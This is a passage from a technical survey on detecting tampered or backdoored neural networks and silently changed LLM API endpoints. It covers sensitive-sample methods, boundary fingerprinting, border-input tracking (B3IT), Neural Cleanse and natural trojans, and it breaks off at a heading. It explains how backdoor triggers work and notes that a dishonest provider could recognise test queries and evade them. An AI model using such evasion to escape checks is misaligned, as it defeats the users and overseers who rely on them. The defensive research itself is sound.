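where h lists the activations of the last hidden layer and δ the assumed weight changes. The solver looks for changes to the pixels of a real speed limit sign that satisfy three conditions:

- the pixel changes stay within chosen limits
- the trusted network still classifies the image as a speed limit sign
- δ · h is at least 1.

The number 1 comes from the detection threshold. Docena and colleagues attribute any change of at least 0.01 in the output probability to an attack, and smaller changes to harmless rounding differences. The original image has a logit of −4.85, or a probability of 0.008. Raising the logit by 1 raises the probability to 0.021, a change of 0.013.

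This conversion is only safe near the original logit. The solver may change the image so much that its logit on the trusted network falls below about −5.12, where a rise of 1 changes the probability by less than 0.01. All the samples they found still exceeded the threshold when tested on a backdoored network.

A solution is also not guaranteed to react to every attack of the assumed form. The paper's formula covers only a typical attack, because adding "for all weight changes" would make it much harder to solve. For changes limited to the output layer, a stronger version would be easy to write. Activations are never negative, so the logit rises least when every increased weight rises by the smallest assumed amount and every decreased weight falls by the largest. Requiring this smallest rise to reach the threshold would cover the whole range of these attacks with one linear inequality.

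Suppose an attack on the example network raises the first output weight by between 0.05 and 0.25 and lowers the second by at most 0.1. At x = 0.5 the second unit contributes nothing, so every such attack raises the output by at least 0.005. At x = 1 the two changes can cancel and leave the output unchanged, even though that input has a far higher weight-gradient score.

### Freeing the least predictable units first

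When Docena and colleagues gave Z3 the whole formula at once, it solved only two of the six networks they tried. They traced the difficulty to the ReLU units and devised a search that starts with every unit fixed on or off. Their method first runs the training data through the network and counts how often each unit is on. In a small illustration with 1,000 inputs, one unit was on for all of them. Another was on for 377, so its usual state was "off" with a predictability of 62%.

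The search then fixes every unit to its usual state, on or off, and looks for a solution. Sensitive samples are slightly altered training or test images, so they should put most units in their usual states. Any solution is also valid for the full network, because the formula requires each fixed unit's sum to have the sign that matches its state. If the solver finds nothing within a time limit, the search lets the least predictable unit be either on or off again and retries.

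The table shows the results with a limit of 20 seconds per attempt. The change in probability is the difference between the trusted network's probability and a backdoored network's probability on the sample found.

| Hidden layers and output | ReLU units | Whole formula at once | Successful attempt | Total time | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30x20x10x1 | 60 | solved | 6th | 111 s | 0.123 |
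| 40x20x20x1 | 80 | out of resources | 4th | 65 s | 0.834 |
| 50x30x10x1 | 90 | solved | 14th | 264 s | 0.352 |
| 50x30x20x1 | 100 | out of resources | 12th | 230 s | 0.025 |
| 60x40x20x1 | 120 | out of resources | 2nd | 36 s | 0.986 |
| 90x60x30x1 | 180 | out of resources | none | out of resources | – |

On the smallest network, the search was slower than solving the whole formula, which took 71 seconds. But the search solved three networks that could not be solved otherwise.

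The times also show that every unsuccessful attempt ran out of time, so Z3 never proved that a fixed combination had no solution. On the smallest network, five unsuccessful attempts at 20 seconds each account for 100 of the 111 seconds. With limits of 60 and 120 seconds, the totals were 312 and 612 seconds, which again leaves about 12 seconds for the successful attempt. The other networks follow the same pattern. The timeouts are surprising for the first attempts, in which no unit can switch. They may occur because the formula still multiplies unknown weight changes by unknown activations, which general solvers handle much less well than linear constraints.

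Docena and colleagues say that their search is complete, meaning that it finds a solution whenever one exists, but the printed pseudocode is incomplete because it never tests the formula with every unit free. Each round of its loop tests the formula and then frees one unit. After the last round frees the last fixed unit, the loop ends and the search reports that no solution exists, without testing the formula again. It therefore misses any solution that needs the most predictable unit in its unusual state, and its report of "no solution" can be false.

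One more test after the loop would fix this. Earlier timeouts would not matter, because the final formula allows every solution that the earlier ones allow. But that test would use the whole formula, which was too hard for Z3 on four of the six networks. If it also runs out of time, the correct answer is "unknown". In practice, the method can therefore find samples for networks on which it could not prove that none exist.

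### Gradient search and solver compared

Neither method finds the most sensitive input. Gradient search finds a local maximum of an approximate score, and the solver stops at the first input that meets the threshold. This matters little to the owner, because one clear difference in the outputs is enough to show that the weights have changed.

The solver accepts a wider range of conditions than gradient search does. The owner can require a particular label or allow several separate sets of inputs, conditions that a projection step handles badly. Gradient search can often approximate them by adding penalties to the score, but the input it finds may violate them slightly.

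Gradient search works on far larger networks than the solver does. It worked for He and colleagues on VGG-16, while the largest network for which the solver found a sample had 120 ReLU units. Docena and colleagues suggest using Reluplex to handle the units that remain free. Today's verification programs could probably handle much larger networks than Z3, but they would need to accept either unknown weight changes or a fixed list of changes.

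Only the solver could prove that no sample exists near a given image, but Z3 produced no such proof in these tests. A proof for one image would also not cover other images.

Neither method can prove that the hosted network is unaltered, even if its outputs match on every sample. *TamperNN* (2019) notes that two classifiers with the same decision boundaries cannot be told apart from their labels alone, and that testing every possible input is generally impossible. Some weight changes cannot be detected even from full outputs, such as the earlier rewriting of the example network as ReLU(10x − 4) − ReLU(10x − 5). That change is harmless, but a backdoor that reacts only to a rare trigger could also leave the outputs for all the samples unchanged.

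### Differences that are not tampering

He and colleagues guarantee zero false positives, arguing that a network always gives the same output for the same input. Docena and colleagues object that this isn't quite true, because platforms round numbers differently.

Measurements on different machines support the objection. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) used small numerical deviations in the outputs to identify the hardware that produced them. It also constructed inputs so close to a decision boundary that the label alone could distinguish different machines. *FloatDoor* (2026) compared the internal values of the language model Qwen3-4B on 23 hardware platforms, and only two of the 253 possible pairs consistently matched. He and colleagues saw no false positives in their tests, but they describe only one server. Their guarantee holds if the owner and the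 provider use the same hardware and software, or if every sample is far enough from a boundary that rounding cannot change its label.

That distance reduces the sensitivity. In the example, an input at exactly 0.45 changes class after any increase in the first output weight, but a rounding error can have the same effect. At x = 0.449, the output is 0.49, safely below the boundary at 0.5. The class then changes only if the weight rises above 10.2, so the check misses increases of less than 2%.

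If the provider returns probabilities, the owner can instead check whether they have changed by more than a threshold. To simulate a harmless difference, Docena and colleagues stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. This changed the outputs for their samples by at most 0.00004, while the backdoors changed them by at least 0.025. A threshold of 0.01 therefore separates the two, at least for small networks and this one type of harmless difference.

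The owner partly decides which changes count as harmless. Docena and colleagues treat a reduction to 16 bits as harmless, while He and colleagues treat a reduction to 8 bits as an attack by a provider who wants to save storage. A sample also cannot distinguish an attack from an update the owner has approved, so the owner has to generate new samples after every update.

### Samples for changes nobody can predict

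Both methods assume that the weights of the last layer will change. Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) object in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* that the owner can hardly know in advance which weights an attacker will modify.

*On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (2019) repeatedly picks images from the training set so that a small number of tests activates as many of the network's parameters as possible. The method resembles the greedy selection by He and colleagues, but it counts parameters instead of units and does not alter the images to make them more sensitive.

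Another approach is to monitor the decision boundaries instead of individual weights, since any change that affects a label must move a boundary. *PublicCheck* (2022) generates inputs near the decision boundary and reports detecting every alteration in its tests with fewer than ten queries. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, look for inputs at which many classes tie. They start from a natural image and use projected gradient ascent to make the probabilities of K chosen classes as equal as possible.

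Their theoretical argument for a large K is weak. They measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the outputs before and after a weight change, and assume that the average change of each probability is zero. The weight change then drops out of the formula, which leaves the entropy of the original output, or log K for a tie between K classes. An unaltered network would get the same value, so the formula measures how undecided the network is rather than how much its output changes.

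A simpler argument leads to the same advice. If K classes tie and a weight change shifts their scores at random, favouring none of them, the class that was narrowly ahead stays ahead with probability 1/K. The chance that the label changes is therefore 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. In tests on a small image classifier that attackers had altered to change its answer for selected images, the detection rate of a single sample rose from 35.7% with two classes to 65.2% with ten. These rates are lower than the calculated probabilities, presumably because the ties are not perfect and the changes are not random.

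In the same tests, against backdoors that heavily change the last layer, He and colleagues' weight-gradient samples did slightly better than two-class boundary samples, by 3.7 and 2.1 percentage points on two networks. But ten-class boundary samples did better than He and colleagues' samples, by 16.7 and 18.5 points. Boundary samples are also quicker to generate, because the search doesn't need a gradient of a gradient. For a vision transformer with 306.5 million parameters, Bai and colleagues generated one sample in 8 seconds, compared with 193 seconds using He and colleagues' method.

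A boundary can move in either direction, and an input on one side of it may reveal movement in only one direction. In the example, the class at x = 0.449 stays at 0 however far the first output weight is lowered. At x = 0.451, the class changes once the weight falls below about 9.8. Gao and colleagues therefore use pairs of inputs, one on each side of a boundary. After they planted backdoors in three image classifiers, a single pair detected the change in 93% to 99.6% of cases, compared with 48% to 86% for random pairs of samples from two earlier boundary methods.

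These pairs may be too sensitive for practical use. Gao and colleagues also retrained the networks with a learning rate of 10⁻⁹, which makes the weight adjustments extremely small. A single pair still detected the change in 78% of cases on one network and 74% on another. A weight of about 0.01, stored with the usual 32 bits, can only change in steps of about 10⁻⁹. Pairs that detect changes so close to the rounding limit would probably also give false alarms when an unchanged network runs on a different graphics processor.

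*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by searching for boundary inputs whose outputs are also highly sensitive to the weights. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends sensitive samples to language models.

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) give the best recent comparison in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. They produced 270 altered networks by changing three types of network, each trained on three image collections, in six ways, including backdoors, retraining of the last layer and compression. The table shows how often the label changed for ordinary images and for samples from five methods. One of these methods, MiSentry, looks for inputs on which the original network gives different outputs from a collection of deliberately altered versions. The last column gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of at least one changed label, assuming the label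 changes independently on each query at the measured rate.

| Test inputs | Label changed | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 41 |
| Weight gradient (He and colleagues) | 13.0% | 22 |
| Collection of altered networks (MiSentry) | 20.8% | 13 |
| Generated images near a boundary (*PublicCheck*) | 29.4% | 9 |
| Ties between many classes | 45.8% | 5 |
| Steep boundaries (*SDBF*) | 49.4% | 5 |

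Using the weight gradient roughly halves the number of queries needed compared with ordinary images. This is far less than the hundredfold reduction He and colleagues reported in their best case, probably because the newer tests include many alterations that their score does not account for. The actual number of queries also varies with the alteration, since subtle changes flip far fewer labels than average. Hoque and colleagues also find that more sensitive test queries are easier for a dishonest provider to recognise.

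## Border inputs that reveal changes in language models

The owner of a network can compare the hosted version with a trusted copy, but most users of a language model have no copy. They send prompts to an API, an interface to a model on the provider's servers, and get text back. They can only check whether the model has changed by comparing its current answers with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) names three groups with a reason to check: developers whose software may stop working properly, researchers who want to reproduce results, and regulators who test a model once and assume that the provider will keep serving it.

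In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began reporting that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes the problem to a routing error, a server misconfiguration and a compiler fault. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's postmortem (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users' reports helped Anthropic find the bugs.

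### Temperature

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and then draws the next token at random. The temperature T, which users of many APIs can set, controls how random the draw is. If token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose only two tokens matter and their logits are 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the token with the higher logit 73% of the time, and at 0.1 it does so 99.995% of the time. At 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit. If the two logits are equal, each token has a probability of 50% at any temperature above 0.

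Suppose a small change to the weights raises one of two tied logits by 0.01. At temperature T = 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, too small a change to notice. At T = 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at T = 0.001 to 99.995%. A low temperature therefore amplifies tiny changes, but only on border inputs, which are prompts where the two logits are tied or nearly tied.

### Signal and noise

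*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., ICML 2026) formalizes this observation as a theorem. The two-token case illustrates most of the idea.

Let g be the difference between the two logits, and d the small amount by which the weight change shifts it. The first token has the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)), and the slope of p with respect to g is p(1 − p)/T. The signal, which is the change in p, is therefore about p(1 − p)·d/T. The noise comes from sampling: each answer is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance p(1 − p). Dividing the squared signal by this variance gives

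p(1 − p)·d²/T².

For a tie, p is ½ and the ratio is d²/(4T²), which grows without limit as T falls. If one token leads, p(1 − p) is roughly exp(−g/T) at low temperatures. This shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio goes to zero.

The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the ratio. The table gives this number for d = 0.01, assuming the tester accepts 5% false alarms and 5% missed changes and knows the original probabilities and the direction of the shift.

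| Temperature | Two tokens tied | One token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430,000 | 550,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,300 | 24 million |
| 0.01 | 43 | about 3 × 10⁴⁴ |

For any number of tokens, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR²(h) = (1/T²) · hᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jh.

Here h is the direction of the weight change, J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights, and p is the vector of token probabilities. The vector Jh gives the rate at which each logit changes, and the whole expression is the probability-weighted variance of these rates across tokens, divided by T². A weight change is therefore easy to detect if it moves the logits of the likely tokens by different amounts. A change that raises all the tied logits equally cannot be detected, but almost no direction h does this exactly.

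The derivation uses Fisher information, which measures how well a single sample can distinguish a distribution from slightly different ones. For two tokens, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and the ratio above is the squared change in p times the Fisher information. When one token is almost certain, the Fisher information is very large, because a single unexpected answer would be strong evidence of a change. But the change in p is then so small that such an answer almost never appears.

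The theorem concerns very small weight changes. If a provider replaces the whole model, the answers to many prompts with a clear leading token will also change, so border inputs are most useful for detecting subtle changes such as light retraining.

### Why ties occur in practice

Two logits would almost never be exactly equal if computers did not round them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20. Rounding alone does not explain why a model's answers vary at T = 0, though, because software that always breaks ties by the same rule would return the same token each time.

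The variation comes from how servers process requests. When a computer adds numbers, the result can depend on the order in which it adds them: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process many users' requests in one batch, and that the batch's size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. A user's logits therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines also found that repeating exactly the same batch gives the same result, which is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work.

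Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the software added numbers in an order that did not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Deterministic software could become a problem for tests that rely on border inputs, because if providers adopt it, every prompt will return a single answer at T = 0, however close the tie. Users could still sample at a slightly higher temperature where the API allows it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Slower speed may limit adoption. In Thinking Machines' test with a smaller model,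 even an improved version of the deterministic software raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

### How B3IT works

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs neither the model's weights nor its logits.

1. **Candidates.** Collect very short prompts, ideally a single token each, to keep the cost low.
2. **Search.** Send each prompt three times at the lowest available temperature and request one token of output.
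3. **Selection.** Keep the prompts that produced more than one answer, and stop after finding five.
4. **Reference.** Send each selected prompt 50 times and record how often each answer appears.
5. **Check.** Later, send each selected prompt three more times.
6. **Comparison.** Measure how far the new answers are from the recorded ones.

A simple search is enough to find border inputs because they are fairly common. Among 20,000 short prompts per model, this procedure found between 105 and 1,182 for each of nine open models.

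Taking two samples per prompt in step 2 instead of three would require about the same number of requests. If two answers are equally likely, two samples reveal both of them half the time, and three samples do so three quarters of the time. Finding one border input therefore takes 4/f requests on average with either number, where f is the share of candidates that are border inputs, but three samples require fewer candidate prompts. With three samples, stopping as soon as a second answer appears would save an average of two thirds of a request per border input found, but the published pseudocode always takes all three.

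### Why one prompt is not enough

The simplest rule for step 6 is to report a change whenever an answer appears in one set of samples but not in the other. If a model has k equally likely answers, the probability of a false alarm with n₁ reference samples and n₂ new samples is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

For two answers, 50 reference samples and three new ones, the first term is negligible and the second is 2 × (½)³ = ¼, the probability that three coin tosses all land on the same side. Missed changes are much rarer. If the altered model always gives one of the two old answers, the rule misses the change only if the other answer never appeared among the 50 reference samples, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

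More prompts help only if the user combines their results sensibly. The published pseudocode reports a change if any prompt shows a mismatch. With five prompts, an unchanged model would cause a false alarm 76% of the time, since 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76. The experiments instead average the total variation distance over the prompts, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If the reference is an even split, three identical answers have a distance of ½ and a two-to-one split has a distance of ⅙. An unchanged model therefore averages ¼, while one that has settled on a single answer for each prompt averages ½. An unchanged model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching ½ on all five prompts.

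In practice, ties are often uneven. If one answer appears 90% of the time, three new samples all match 73% of the time, so the simple rule would be useless. The distance works better here because three copies of the common answer are only 0.1 away from the reference.

### Tests on altered and commercial models

The researchers tested B3IT on TinyChange, a benchmark that makes slight changes to open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or setting some weights to zero. They measured detection quality by ROC AUC, the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

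B3IT scored 0.9 with five prompts and three samples per prompt. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. At the same cost, the next best method that uses only output tokens scored 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning. For a fixed number of requests, using more prompts worked better than taking more samples per prompt.

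An AUC of 0.9 is too low to justify raising an alarm based on a single hourly check. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a user would get about 88 false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait until a difference persists.

The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. The table gives the share of endpoints on which the search succeeded.

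| Search | At least one border input | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts | 73% | 66% |
| 2,000 prompts | 76% | 69% |
| 2,000 prompts, including models that must reason before they answer | 78% | 69% |

These endpoints were all cheap, averaging at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the shares may differ for the most capable models. How a provider runs a model also seems to affect how many border inputs a search finds. In an earlier search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens of border inputs through Anthropic's own API but none in almost 15,000 requests through Amazon Bedrock. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

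Border inputs transfer poorly from one model to another. The odds that a prompt is a border input are 2.4 times as high if it is a border input for the same model at another provider, but only 1.07 times as high if it is one for a different model. This is unsurprising, because small changes in the weights can change a model's output on a border input, but it means users have to run a new search for every endpoint.

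The researchers monitored the 53 endpoints that had border inputs, out of an earlier set of 93. They checked each one daily for 23 days and counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. A public changelog directly confirms only one of these changes, and nobody knows how many real changes the test missed. The threshold is strict, because a model that settles on one of two equally common answers has a distance of exactly 0.5. The rule is therefore more likely to detect larger changes that bring new answers.

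### Log probabilities, longer answers and trusted copies

Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Log-probability tracking, an earlier method by Chauvin and colleagues, sends the single letter "x" several times, averages each token's log probability and compares the averages with earlier ones. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, it pools the old and new samples, splits them at random many times and counts how often a split gives a difference at least as large.

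This method needs no ties, because a shift in a logit directly changes the numbers it uses. The table compares it with two methods that use only the text of the answers, on an earlier version of TinyChange with five models.

| Method | ROC AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

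Log-probability tracking is the better choice where log probabilities are available, since it costs less than a tenth as much as B3IT and detects changes at least as well. Its main drawback is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. For six of the ten providers, the rate of change ranged from 0.8 changes per endpoint per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. B3IT's eight changes correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The two studies tracked different endpoints and used different rules, but both suggest that an endpoint typically changes about once or twice a year.

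*Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks for a change by comparing two samples of text. In the tests above, the method used 25 prompts with answers of up to 50 tokens and counted the positions at which two answers differ. If answers from different dates differ more than answers from the same date, the model has probably changed. The method covers more of what users receive than a single-token test does, but random sampling adds a lot of noise, so detecting a small change takes many answers.

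Two other methods work only for users who have the model's weights. ESF, a 2025 method related to gradient-built sensitive samples, uses the activations of the last hidden layer to choose prompts whose responses are highly sensitive to tampering. Token-DiFR, from *DiFR* (2025), needs no special prompts. It compares each token from the provider with the one that a trusted copy would have picked with the same random seed, and scores the difference between their logits. For Llama 3.1 8B, it detected every tested misconfiguration within a few thousand tokens, even when the provider and the user had different graphics processors.

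### Substituted models and partial changes

B3IT compares a model with its own past, so it cannot detect that a provider served the wrong model from the start. This is a concern with shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three of them, and the answers of one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed significantly from those of the official models. The paper cautions that passing the test would not prove that a service is honest.

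*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the official API by asking both questions at the edge of the official model's knowledge. On these questions, the official model may repeatedly give an answer that other models do not. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, but with so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

Few customers send the same single token several times a day, so a dishonest provider could also recognise B3IT's queries and answer only those with the original model. KBF's questions look ordinary, so they should be harder to recognise.

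A change is also harder to detect when it affects only some requests, as in the Claude case. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server, the average distance in B3IT rises by at most 0.16. With evenly split answers, it would rise from 0.25 to at most 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, so B3IT with these settings would probably have missed the routing error even in its worst hour. To detect such partial changes, *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. It first corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, such as a different temperature, and then counts the answers that remain unusually improbable. The paper reports that this detects low rates of substitution with few queries.

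Users who monitor many endpoints may prefer the approach of *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which uses the same prompts for every model. B3IT may have to search for new border inputs after each change, because the old ties may have disappeared.

### Causes of a detected change

These tests can detect changes that are not malicious and do not involve the weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) shows that such a test can react to a different sampling temperature. New graphics processors can alter the answers too, as can a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider may sincerely believe an endpoint is unchanged even though its behaviour has changed.

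The B3IT researchers could confirm only one change, a public replacement. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI's *Deprecations* lists this as an upgrade within the same lineage. The company's policy promises three days' notice of upgrades and lets customers keep the old version on dedicated servers. Still, the new model is about twice as large, and customers who missed the notice could reasonably call it a different model. Cloudflare (2026) similarly announced that it would redirect requests for Kimi K2.5 to the more expensive Kimi K2.6.

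Other changes involve wrongdoing. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees. An attacker might also retrain a model to plant a trigger, which could break a tie just as harmless retraining does. A user who finds a broken tie therefore has to look elsewhere for the cause, starting with the provider's changelog.

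Users can also notice worse answers when the API has not changed. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its programming tool Claude Code: it lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write shorter answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that neither the API nor the weights were affected. A test of the API would therefore have correctly shown no change.

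## Whether high sensitivity is evidence of a backdoor

Someone who downloads a network from a stranger usually has no trusted copy and no record of earlier outputs, so there is nothing to compare the network with. They can only look for something suspicious in the network itself. Many detection methods look for a kind of sensitivity, on the following reasoning:

- A backdoor lets a small pattern, the trigger, change the output for almost any input.
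- A clean network has no such pattern, or only larger ones.
- A search can find the smallest pattern that works.
- An unusually small pattern is therefore grounds for suspecting a backdoor.

Here, one fixed pattern has to work on nearly all inputs, whereas in earlier sections each input could have its own worst perturbation. A network can have a backdoor without being unusually sensitive in that earlier sense. Suppose we give the example network a second input t, such as the brightness of a corner pixel, and add 10·ReLU(t − 0.9) to its output. When t is 0, the network behaves as before, and small changes to t have no effect. Setting t to 1 adds 1 to the output, which puts every input in class 1. The gradient with respect to t is zero at every ordinary input, so ranking those inputs by gradient would not reveal the backdoor.

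### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, applies this reasoning to image classifiers. It needs the network's weights and some correctly labelled clean images. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives every pixel a colour, and a mask m, which determines how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces:

new pixel = (1 − m)·old pixel + m·Δ, with m between 0 and 1.

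The size of a trigger is the sum of its mask values, so a solid square of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16.

1. **Target.** Pick a class and assume that it is the one the attacker wants.
2. **Search.** Use gradient steps to find the m and Δ that minimise the loss for that class over the clean images, plus λ times the size of the trigger. Adjust λ so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the images to the class.
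3. **Repetition.** Do the same for every other class, which gives one pattern size per class.
4. **Spread.** Take the median size, then the median distance of the sizes from it, and multiply that distance by 1.4826. For a normal distribution, the result equals the standard deviation.
5. **Flagging.** Divide each size's distance from the median by this spread to get its anomaly index. Flag a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

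The sizes in the next table are invented to show how the calculation behaves for a network with nine classes.

| Invented case | Pattern sizes | Median | Spread | Index of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class has a backdoor | 16, 50, 55, 58, 60, 63, 66, 70, 75 | 60 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| No backdoor | 40, 50, 55, 58, 60, 63, 66, 70, 75 | 60 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Four classes have backdoors | 16, 16, 16, 16, 60, 63, 66, 70, 75 | 60 | 22.2 | 1.98 |

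The method correctly flags the first network. It also flags the second, where one class happens to need a pattern a third smaller than the median. It misses the third, because four small patterns increase the spread so much that none of them counts as an outlier.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six networks with backdoors. The smallest pattern had an index above 3 in all six and below 2 in the corresponding clean networks. The next table compares the attackers' triggers with the patterns that the search recovered.

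| Task | Classes | Planted trigger | Recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

Every recovered pattern worked on more than 97.5% of images. In the last two networks, though, the recovered pattern looked unlike the planted trigger and appeared in a different part of the image. The search had found another, much smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor. This is good enough for detection, but a recovered pattern may not show what the attacker's trigger looks like.

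The search took about 15 seconds per class on the YouTube network, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping early for most classes reduced this to 1.3 hours. For the largest networks, a full search could take up to 17 days.

### How much an index above 2 proves

Wang, Yao and colleagues interpret an index above 3 as a probability of more than 99.7% that the network has a backdoor. But 99.7% is the proportion of sizes that would lie within three standard deviations of the centre if the sizes followed a normal distribution, not the probability of a backdoor.

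False flags also become more likely as the number of classes grows. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall more than two standard deviations below the median. A clean network with 43 classes would then have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, and one with 1,283 classes would have about 29 of them. In the backdoored YouTube network, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor as well as the one that did. But it flagged none in the clean version, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide.

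Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1% of the networks on a website have backdoors, and a detector catches all of these but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Of 10,000 networks, it flags 100 with backdoors and 495 without, so only 17% of its alarms are real. The original tests were too small to show whether the false-alarm rate is as low as 5%. They included only five different clean networks, because two of the backdoored networks were made from the same one. None of the five caused a false alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as 45%.

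Neural Cleanse also misses some backdoors. On the traffic signs, it failed once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, or once more than eight of the 43 classes had a backdoor. Finding a trigger that works only on images of one class requires a separate search for every pair of classes. In *Checkerboard* (2026), Neural Cleanse's index was only 0.96 and 1.12 on two backdoored classifiers, because the method favours small local patterns and the trigger was faint and covered the whole image.

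Most other defences have had similarly easy tests. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder collection. Few papers tested defences against attackers who knew about them, and many did not report enough about how the defence behaves without an attack to estimate false alarms. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that the same defence could work well in one setting and poorly in another.

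### Small patterns in clean networks

Ordinary networks have adversarial examples around almost every input. This is consistent with the claim that clean networks lack small effective patterns, because an adversarial perturbation is normally computed for one image and fails on others.

But research on universal adversarial perturbations has also found single changes that make a clean network misclassify most images. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) searched for 3 × 3 pixel patches that would do this to a small digit classifier they had trained on clean data. For two of the ten digits, they found a patch that made the classifier label at least 80% of the test images as that digit. This is less than the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires, but the patch covers only about 1% of the image.

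*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls such weaknesses natural trojans. The report summarises TrojAI, a multi-year programme in which a US intelligence research agency had teams compete to detect backdoors. Natural trojans can arise when a network learns a shortcut from its training data, for example by associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger.

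Whether the cause of the sensitivity matters depends on what the user wants to decide. A company choosing a network for a security gate should reject one that a small sticker can fool, whether or not someone planted the weakness. In a dispute with the supplier, the sticker would be poor evidence of a backdoor. Comparing the network with others trained on the same data would help, because a shortcut in the data should produce similar patterns in several of them, while a planted trigger should work in only one.

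### Whether a search finds the trigger

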